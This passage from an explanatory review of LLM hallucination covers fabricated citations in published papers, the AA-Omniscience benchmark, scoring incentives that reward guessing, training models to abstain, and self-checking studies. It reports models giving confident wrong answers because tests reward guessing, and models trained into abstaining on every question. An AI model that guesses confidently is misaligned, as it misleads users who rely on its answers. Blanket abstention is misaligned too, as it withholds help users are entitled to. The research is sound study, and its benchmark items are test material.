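| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 59.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 75.8% | 94.5% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 75.8% | 68.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 95.3% | 94.6% |

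These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released better ones. The "search on" column is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Xu and colleagues turned on search through a company that resells access to many models, and turned on chain-of-thought prompting at the same time. For ten of the 13 models, the result changed by less than four points. Working search would probably have changed the results more, so the setting may often have had no effect. The table mostly shows what models produce from memory.

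The prompt also made invalid references more likely. It required an exact number of references and ruled out apologies and empty lists, so a model with good information about six papers still had to supply ten. Invalid references were most common among recent papers, rising from 28% of those dated 2000 to 99% of those dated 2025, which the models' training text could hardly have covered. Real titles also recurred much more often than invented ones across repeats of the same prompt.

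In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents under varying citation requirements, then checked the references against three indexes. Stricter requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, the documents more often contained claims with no support. Davis and Mahmoud do not specify in their abstract whether the systems could search the web, and 36 documents are too few for a reliable comparison of four products. Still, the result gives teachers and editors reason to doubt that asking for more references will make a chatbot's text more trustworthy.

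Tools that retrieve papers before writing are much less likely to cite papers that do not exist. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, took 50 references each from Consensus and Undermind, two academic search tools, and ran them through a checker, which flagged seven as particularly suspicious. All seven were real works with faulty records. A sample of 100 can't rule out that these tools occasionally invent a reference, but their design makes it unlikely. Typically, the software labels each paper it has retrieved, and the model cites papers by label. Ordinary code then rejects any label not on the list and fills in the reference from the database. The model therefore never writes the title or the authors' names, although it can still misreport what the paper found.

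Access to an index may also explain why two tests of models as checkers gave contradictory results. Xu and colleagues showed each model 100 references from published papers, half of them valid, and asked whether each was valid. On average the models were right 38% of the time, and GPT-5 scored 36%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so unusable replies may have counted as wrong. But in the legal test by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, GPT-5 caught every non-existent case when it could search legal databases.

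### Chatbots, paper mills and careless authors

Three groups could account for the rise: authors who use language models without checking the output, paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts), and authors who make mistakes without using a language model. The groups overlap, since a paper mill can use a chatbot, and an invented reference gets published only if the author citing it fails to look it up.

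People made citation errors before chatbots existed, and such errors are still common. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in 0.76% to 0.98% of the papers published each year from 2020 to 2024. The share rose to 1.61% in 2025. If ordinary errors continued at their earlier rate, they would account for more than half of the affected papers in 2025. One paper at a security conference in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, cited an article called "Heimdallr" from conference proceedings that contain no such article. Another 16 papers cited AugMix under a wrong title, an error that Xu and colleagues traced to the "cite" button on a website that hosts conference papers.

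The rise itself is harder to explain without language models. Zhao and colleagues estimated how much of the writing in arXiv abstracts came from models, and found more missing references in fields with heavier use (a moderate correlation of 0.44) and in individual papers with heavier use. The fabricated references also have features that typing mistakes would not produce. The real researchers they name have on average 69% more publications than those named in comparable genuine references, as one would expect from a program that combines names common in its training text.

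The timing is harder to explain, because both audits found the steepest rise from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Topaz and colleagues point to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper, but preprints, which don't wait for peer review, show the same delay. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise followed newer tools that search the web and assemble reference lists automatically. If so, some kinds of search have worsened the problem by making it easier to add references that nobody has read.

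Paper mills contribute. Topaz and colleagues found 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025 with the same two core co-authors and 15 fabricated references between them, on subjects as remote from surgery as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. In a paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references they checked were fabricated. But 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers they found contained only one or two fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues also found a few fakes spread across many papers, which suggests that most come from authors who accepted a chatbot's suggestions without checking. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues also named changes in what the archive indexes as a possible cause of the increase.

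In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 13 of 75 researchers who used AI admitted citing papers it suggested that they had not read, and 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. The sample is small, but Zhao and colleagues also found that review removes few missing references. They compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had missing references with the published versions, and 85.3% of those references were still there. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references get through on arXiv, where volunteer moderators screen submissions without auditing the references.

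### What publishers do about it

Publishers have corrected very few of the papers found so far. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of those his team flagged remained uncorrected, so publishers had acted on about 45. Tay mentions a separate case in which Springer Nature retracted a machine learning book because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references.

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a disagreement about how to penalize fabricated references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, partly because this might make authors check more carefully. Topaz and David Resnik, an integrity researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, would make retraction depend on how much the paper relies on the reference.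 Their approach seems fairer when a paper has only one or two incidental fakes, as many do, but someone must judge each case. Bauchner and Rivara's rule is simpler but would remove some papers whose results are sound. The publisher PLOS does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent.

*Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026), a sarcastically titled post on a statistics blog, cites an independent analysis that found hallucinated references in at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, about 1% of the total. Computer scientists disagreed about whether conferences should retract such papers or let the authors correct them. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with hallucinated references at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half came from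 the most recent conference, so the problem was growing quickly even among specialists in language models.

arXiv has gone furthest. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, then chair of its computer science section, announced that authors would face a one-year ban if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a model's output. Hallucinated references count, as do leftover remarks from the chatbot and placeholder data. Dietterich's reasoning, which 404 Media quotes, was that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that this enforces existing policy and that the site uses a detection algorithm as well as complaints from readers. After the year is over, authors can ask for reinstatement, but some must first submit work that has passed peer review elsewhere, typically three times.

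Integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The high standard of proof is still sensible, because seven in ten of CiteVerifier's flags were false alarms, and a ban based on an automated flag alone would punish many innocent authors.

The other difficulty is the number of submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier. Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each author to two submissions a month while it improves its moderation tools. It had already stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025, and in January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established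 author (Gault, 2026).

Topaz and colleagues want publishers to check references automatically before peer review, and 70% of the researchers in Xu and colleagues' survey strongly supported such checks. People would then have to review many flagged references by hand. CiteVerifier raised about 4.5 flags per 100 papers, and at that rate arXiv's September submissions would have produced around 1,800 flags, most of them false alarms. Publishers can reduce this work by passing it to authors. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns articles with suspect references to their authors, who should be able to produce the papers they cited, and usually rejects an article if more than a small proportion of its references are suspect.

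## Confident wrong answers to short factual questions

Counting a model's errors is easiest when each question has one short, known answer, because a grader only has to compare the reply with that answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, has thousands of such questions and counts abstentions separately from wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2, which led the test in early December 2026, answered 79% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to most of the rest instead of abstaining.

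### What the test measures

The original version of the *AA-Omniscience* benchmark (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. A second language model marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. It marks a reply such as "I'm not certain" as not attempted, even if the reply also mentions a possible answer.

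The models have no search engine or other tools, so the test covers only what they can produce from memory. The prompt tells them to say so when they don't know the answer, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". It does not specify how many points they lose for a wrong answer.

The test produces three scores. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions leave it unchanged. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

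Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 30. Its accuracy is 50%, and its net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, is 30. Its hallucination rate is 40%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 50 questions it did not answer correctly. This rate is easy to confuse with the chance that an answer is wrong, which is 20 out of 70, or 29%.

### How the scores come apart

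The 2025 results show how little accuracy reveals about guessing. The table combines figures from Jackson and colleagues with others calculated from them.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | about −10 |

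Claude 4.5 Haiku answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5, but had a better net score because it abstained much more often. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such models may suit systems with search tools, where an abstention can trigger a lookup.

In December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between the two means that about 12% of its responses were wrong. Since 21% of its responses were not correct, its hallucination rate was about 12 out of 21, or 57%. (Rounding in the published scores means it could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

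Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, had the lowest hallucination rate, about 4%. Its accuracy was at most about 66%, because with so few wrong answers, a higher accuracy would have put its net score above 64 and in the top three, which were all settings of Fable 5.2. If Carbon did get 66% right, only about 2% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 13% of Fable's. Fable would give more correct answers, but someone who can't check each one might reasonably prefer Carbon.

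Small models can have low hallucination rates. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the test, 8%, and its name indicates that it has 1.7 billion weights, very few by current standards. OpenAI's article on hallucinations explains how this can happen. A small model that has learned no Māori can abstain on a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate whether its answer is right.

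Scores from version 1.1 are not comparable with earlier ones. The new version, launched in October 2026, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. In August, it had also replaced the model that grades the answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the older version, it reported a top accuracy of 57% and a lowest hallucination rate of 17% in spring 2026. The best models have clearly improved since then, because top accuracy rose to 79% even though the questions got harder, but the difference between the two scores doesn't measure how much they improved.

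Leaked questions probably do not explain the high scores. Across 86 models, the average net score on the published questions was within 0.2 points of the average on the private ones.

### Why pretraining produces false answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues offer one explanation for such errors in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), which revises their 2025 preprint. They argue that pretraining makes some false answers unavoidable, and that the usual way of grading models then discourages developers from removing them.

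The argument about pretraining compares two tasks. One is to generate valid statements. The other is to classify statements as valid or false, when half come from the training text (which the theory assumes to be free of errors) and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can do the second task, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are 364 plausible falsehoods, for instance, the classifier accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/364, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that the two error rates are linked:

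rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misclassification − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

The factor of 2 appears because half the statements in the classification test are valid and half are false, which halves the weight of each mistake. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration in the text a model generates, not in its stated confidence. It is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the cut-off and how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

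A birthday that never appears in the training text shows how the inequality works. Of the 365 possible dates, one is right and 364 are false. Ignoring abstentions, a calibrated model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all of them. Its only error is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. With δ at zero, the inequality gives a false output rate of at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks one of the 365 dates at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

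A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate the share of birthdays missing from the training text. If many facts in a sample appear exactly once, many more probably do not appear at all. The share of facts seen once therefore estimates how often the next question will concern a fact the model has never seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should give false birthdays at least 20% of the time.

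The full theorem subtracts correction terms, which matter mainly when there is little data. The largest is about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and half a percentage point for a billion. The bound is also close to the best possible. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows this with a simple program that memorises every answer in its training text. On any other question, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its rate of false answers is about the same as the share of facts that appear once in the training text.

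Consistent with the theory, models rarely get a country's capital or Einstein's birthday wrong, because the training text repeats these facts many times. Kalai and colleagues also cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the relationship.

Rarity in the training text explains fabricated references less well. Researchers publicise their papers on web pages and CVs, so few titles should appear only once, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. This is a different source of error, in which the model is badly suited to the task even when the training text contains the answer. Older language models that predicted each word from only the previous two had an extreme form of this problem. After "completely out of", they could not use the sentence's opening "She" or "He" to choose between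 "her mind" and "his mind".

### Why guessing pays

Training after pretraining could teach a model to abstain on questions it would get wrong. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. Guessing is better whenever the model has any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of guessing a stranger's birthday correctly.

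Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while the company's newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, but if the percentage of wrong answers were subtracted from the percentage of correct ones, it would score −56, compared with −5 for GPT-5-mini.

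Test scores affect models indirectly, through developers' choices of data, training methods and which models to release. A change that reduces wrong answers can therefore make a model look worse if it also reduces accuracy.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × L, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the tester sets L = t/(1 − t).

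For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points.

| Probability of being right | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 | Answer |

(OpenAI's 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2.) A 50% threshold gives a penalty of 1 point, as in the AA-Omniscience net score, and a 90% threshold gives a penalty of 9.

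Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT once used them. Kalai and colleagues also want testers to state the penalty in the question, because the right amount of caution depends on the stakes. A made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. They also want the most influential tests to adopt penalties, since developers can ignore a separate hallucination test that few people look at.

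Artificial Analysis has partly done this. Its main index, which combines nine tests, gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucinations a weight of 5%. But this weighting can create a new bad incentive. Suppose a model with Fable 5.2's scores turned one abstention per hundred questions into a right answer. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.10 points to the index. But its 12 wrong answers would now be out of 20 responses that were not correct, instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, subtracting about 0.14 points. The model would lose points overall for getting another question right, which wouldn't happen with the net score.

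### Whether models adjust to a stated penalty

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded by newer models. They asked each question once without mentioning the scoring and again with a stated threshold of 0%, 50%, 75% or 90%.

With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. Under a penalty of 1 point, stating the rule raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained less. But under penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models averaged below zero, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

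A stated scoring rule can also make a cautious model guess. When GPT-5-mini was told that only right answers would count, it almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's. It had previously abstained on some questions it could answer correctly.

The experiment mainly tested whether the scoring rule affects the case for adopting a safeguard. The safeguard generates two answers to each question, has the same model compare them, and abstains if they disagree. The table shows its effect when the prompt did not mention the scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

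| Model | Right | Right with safeguard | Wrong | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard cut wrong answers by a third for Claude Opus 4.5 and by about two-thirds for the other models, but it lowered accuracy for all of them. A developer judged on accuracy would therefore have a reason to leave it out. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. The improvement at zero penalty is less impressive because the researchers changed the safeguard there to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

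### How much the scoring explains

The Nature experiment shows that scoring can change which system looks best, but not that scoring made the models guess. Testing that requires training the same model under different rules, as Terven and colleagues did in early experiments on a small open model, Qwen3-14B. One version received a point for each right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Another lost points for wrong answers, with the penalty depending on the confidence required. Both then took tests that penalised errors, on which a model that always abstains scores 0. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the version trained with penalties averaged 0.03 and the other −0.13. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, they averaged −0.04 and −0.35. Two smaller models showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that rewarding only right answers encourages guessing,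 although large commercial models go through much more varied training.

But scoring can't be the whole explanation. The AA-Omniscience prompt states that abstaining is better than being wrong, yet GPT-5 gave a wrong answer on about four-fifths of the questions it did not get right. The four models in the Nature experiment also guessed too often when the prompt stated a heavy penalty for wrong answers. A model can follow the scoring rule and still lose points if it overestimates its chance of being right.

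Developers also have more freedom than the theory might suggest. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it was less accurate on SimpleQA than an older model, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon rarely guesses. Three of the four researchers behind the theory worked at OpenAI, and attributing guessing to shared tests shifts some responsibility away from the companies that choose which scores to pursue.

People also rarely specify a confidence threshold when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model could do well on tests that state the penalty for a wrong answer and still guess in ordinary conversation. The choice between answering and abstaining is also cruder than normal speech, where a person might offer a guess and say that it is one.

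OpenAI's preprint disputes some researchers' claim that hallucination is inevitable, arguing that this is true only of models straight after pretraining. A program could answer questions using only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, abstain on everything else, and never hallucinate. This is correct, but such a program would be of little use to most people. The preprint also cites theoretical work showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. A more useful question is how many right answers a model must give up to avoid a given number of wrong ones.

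Penalties for wrong answers would not remove every error, even from a perfectly calibrated model. With a confidence threshold of 75%, the model should give an answer that has an 80% chance of being right, and one in five such answers will be wrong. A misconception that a model treats as certain would also pass any threshold.

### Training models to abstain

Abstaining too often is a risk, partly because some scores reward it. On the original AA-Omniscience test, a model that refused every question would have had a net score of 0 and ranked fourth out of 36. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that halving the penalty for wrong answers would make refusing every question less attractive.

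In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They gave 1 point for a right answer, deducted 1 point for a wrong one, and varied the reward for "I don't know".

| Model | Reward for "I don't know" | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | Before training, no such option | 67.5% | 32.5% | none |
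| Qwen-3-4B | −0.25 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | Before training, no such option | 46.8% | 53.2% | none |
| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With the highest reward, Qwen's wrong answers fell by 22 percentage points and its right answers by almost 20. Its abstentions were better than random, because the share of its answers that were right rose from 67.5% to 82%. The trained model is an improvement if a wrong answer does at least about 0.9 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which is usually true for medical questions but might not be for a pub quiz. The figures could be off by several points, because the researchers tested on only about 100 questions.

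A reward that suits one model can lead another to abstain on every question, as it did with Granite. When "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, answering has the higher expected reward only if the chance of being right is above 65%. Granite was right less than half the time, so unless it could tell which of its answers were more likely to be right, its best policy was to always abstain.

On mathematics problems that required a written answer, by contrast, Granite almost never abstained before training, and reinforcement learning did not change this. A reward for abstaining has no effect if the model never abstains. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained Granite on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After further reinforcement learning, wrong answers fell from 50% to 26%, but right answers also fell, from 50% to 35%.

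In their main experiment, published in October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared four ways of training Qwen3-14B to abstain when its confidence was below a required level, set at 65% or 85%. Before this training, with the threshold stated in the prompt, the model answered 79% of the TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those wrong. After training, it answered between 28% and 46% of the questions and got 22% to 31% of those wrong, which scored about as well as abstaining on every question. The results varied too much between runs to show which training method was best.

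Leaving the answering model unchanged and training a separate component to decide which answers to show worked better. The system answered 31% of the TriviaQA questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the original model's own judgment of each answer let through only 20%, and 23% of those were wrong.

But the component had learned from TriviaQA questions, and it did much worse on NQ-Open, where it showed answers to fewer than 10% of the questions and 43% of those answers were wrong. This was partly because the automatic grader sometimes rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. Even after the researchers corrected a sample of the grades by hand, the system did not score above zero. A developer who trains a model to abstain on one kind of question therefore needs to test it again before relying on its abstentions on another kind.

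## Asking a model to check its own answer

Training a model to abstain is up to its developer, but a user can ask the model whether an answer it has given is right. This takes one more message and no outside source.

Early research on asking models to check their own answers was promising. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had models propose answers and then judge whether those answers were true. The probability that a large model gave to the word "True" was a good guide to whether its answer was right. But a chatbot's user sees only a "yes" or a "no", which can be much less reliable.

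### A self-check on 7,227 trivia questions

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured how reliable a model's "yes" or "no" is when it checks its own answer. They gave 7,227 questions from TriviaQA to Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. The model first gave a short answer without reasoning and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a new prompt, the researchers showed it the question and its answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Finally, they showed it this verdict and asked it to answer the question again.

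Gemma's first answers were right 75.5% of the time. When asked to check its answers, Gemma confirmed 98% of the right ones, but also 68% of the wrong ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 questions.

| | Model replies "yes" | Model replies "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 740 | 15 | 755 |
| Answer is wrong | 167 | 78 | 245 |
| Total | 907 | 93 | 1,000 |

A "no" is much more informative than a "yes". After a "yes", the answer is right in 740 of 907 cases, or 82%, compared with about 76% before the check. After a "no", it is wrong in 78 of 93 cases, or 84%, compared with about 25% before. A wrong answer is 16 times as likely as a right one to get a "no", but a right answer is only 1.4 times as likely as a wrong one to get a "yes". Someone who looked up only the 93 rejected answers would find 78 errors and miss 167.

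A model's confirmation of its own answers is least reliable on the kinds of questions it most often gets wrong. Suppose the model still confirmed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones on harder questions, but got only 400 of 1,000 right. It would then say "yes" to 392 right answers and 408 wrong ones, so a confirmed answer would be more likely wrong than right.

The confidence levels that Gemma had chosen earlier separated right answers from wrong ones better than its verdicts did. Their AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the verdicts (calculated from the table). A "yes" covers both near-certain and shaky answers, so a confidence level is more useful for deciding which answers to look up first.

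Gemma was much better at rejecting errors it had not made. Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write false answers to 1,929 of the questions. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible ones and 2% of the completely unrelated ones, compared with 59% of its own errors on the same set of questions. Gemma knew the right answer to most of these questions, which made a false one easy to reject, whereas its own errors came from questions where its knowledge had failed. The difference therefore doesn't show that Gemma favours its own work.

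The second attempt raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma replaced 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had confirmed, but only about a third of the replacements were right. The gain is a little uncertain because GPT-4o graded both attempts, and its grades agreed with a simple text comparison for 93% of the first answers but only 84% of the second, which were longer and more rambling.

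A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, showed the same pattern on trivia. It got 58.5% of its first answers right, confirmed 95% of those and rejected about half of its wrong answers. As a result, 73% of the answers it confirmed were right, up from 58.5% overall, and about 88% of the answers it rejected were wrong.

But the pattern did not hold on every task. In another test, Gemma had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its verdicts on its own answers varied much only on the "neutral" items, where it rejected 66% of its wrong answers but also 45% of its right ones. About half of the answers it rejected were right.

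### Signals behind the verdict

A model can reject an answer it has just produced because judging a finished answer is a different computation from producing it. Kumaran and colleagues made Gemma always choose the most likely next token, so the probabilities that produced an answer could not also be the reason for rejecting it. They compare this with human memory, in which a person may fail to recall a name but still recognise that a suggested name is wrong.

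To look for signs of this second computation, the researchers recorded Gemma's activations at the line break right after the answer, before the model had processed the instruction to check it. A probe trained on these activations predicted Gemma's later verdict with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.91 for a combination of token probabilities, stated confidence and whether the answer was right. The gap was larger among wrong answers alone, where the probe reached 0.96 and the combination 0.72.

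So the model evaluates its answer before anyone asks it to, and its stated confidence conveys only part of that evaluation. But the probe predicts whether Gemma will confirm its answer, not whether the answer is correct, so an accurate probe will predict a "yes" when Gemma is about to confirm a wrong answer.

A second probe predicted which errors the model could fix. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, stated confidence barely predicted which changes would succeed (AUROC 0.52). The probe scored 0.61, which is better than chance but too low to rely on. It scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on the false answers written by GPT-4o and on the sentence task.

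The researchers also tested whether the activity at the line break influences the model's verdict. When they replaced the model's representation of the answer with an average over other answers, the model could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activity at one layer of the line break brought back about three-quarters of that ability. Disrupting only the line break had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

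These experiments tested two open models that are small by current standards. The answers were a few words long, and the prompts ruled out reasoning. A larger model that works through a question again might catch more of its errors, so it is important to test other models too.

### Whether models act on their own doubts

A model can imitate the way people express doubt, so Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, studied models' behaviour rather than their stated confidence. In his Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's score by either answering each question or passing it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen. A model with usable information about its own uncertainty should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong.

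Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, so he could compare its choices to answer or pass with its earlier results. He also adjusted for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length, because a model could pass on every long physics question without using any information about its own ability. Many models still did better than chance, and newer ones generally did better than older ones. But the effect was weak. Across 17 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the adjusted correlation between choosing to answer and being right never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect.

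Some of these models seldom passed on a question even when the teammate had a perfect record. A low score may therefore partly reflect a habit from training and not just a lack of self-knowledge.

In Ackerman's other game, he told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model had to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Some recent models had modest success, but they weren't always the ones that did well at delegating.

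*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested something closer to everyday work. In one experiment, 16 mostly open models worked on tasks with two parts from different fields, and could either do a part themselves or hand it to a tool or a person. Wang counted "confident failures", parts in a model's weaker fields that it did itself and got wrong. At first, 60% of the parts in weaker fields were confident failures. Giving the models their own test scores for each field made no significant difference. When an outside program used those scores to decide which parts a model was allowed to do itself, the rate fell to 14%, a reduction of 76%, although another part of the paper gives the reduction as 62%.

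The comparison favours the outside program because handing work over never counts as a failure. Showing the models their scores did not change their behaviour. An organisation that knows where a model is weak should therefore set its own rule for when to look things up, rather than tell the model about the weakness and hope it becomes more careful.

Wang also found that models overestimate how well they will do on tasks that combine two fields. All 16 models had an average confidence above 73% on such tasks, but none got more than 54% of them right.

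### Stated confidence in leading models

Some newer models state their confidence much more accurately than others. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. A wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the total before averaging and a right one adds 0.01, so lower scores are better. A model that picked one of the four options at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875.

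Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than someone would by guessing at random and reporting their true chance of being right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models in the test. Reasoning seemed to help, since GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting and about 0.12 at its two higher ones. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these differences don't come from better confidence estimates alone.

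Accuracy also complicates the calibration results on a test of 2,500 very hard questions described in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*. When the test came out, models got less than 10% right and had calibration errors above 80 points. By autumn 2026, the top-scoring model had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points. Its lower error could come entirely from giving more right answers, rather than from better self-knowledge. A model that always stated 94% confidence would have an error of 85 points at 9% accuracy and about 39 points at 54.8% accuracy.

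The second-place model is a clearer case of progress. It got 46.5% right with a calibration error of only 20 points, so its average confidence was at most about 67%.

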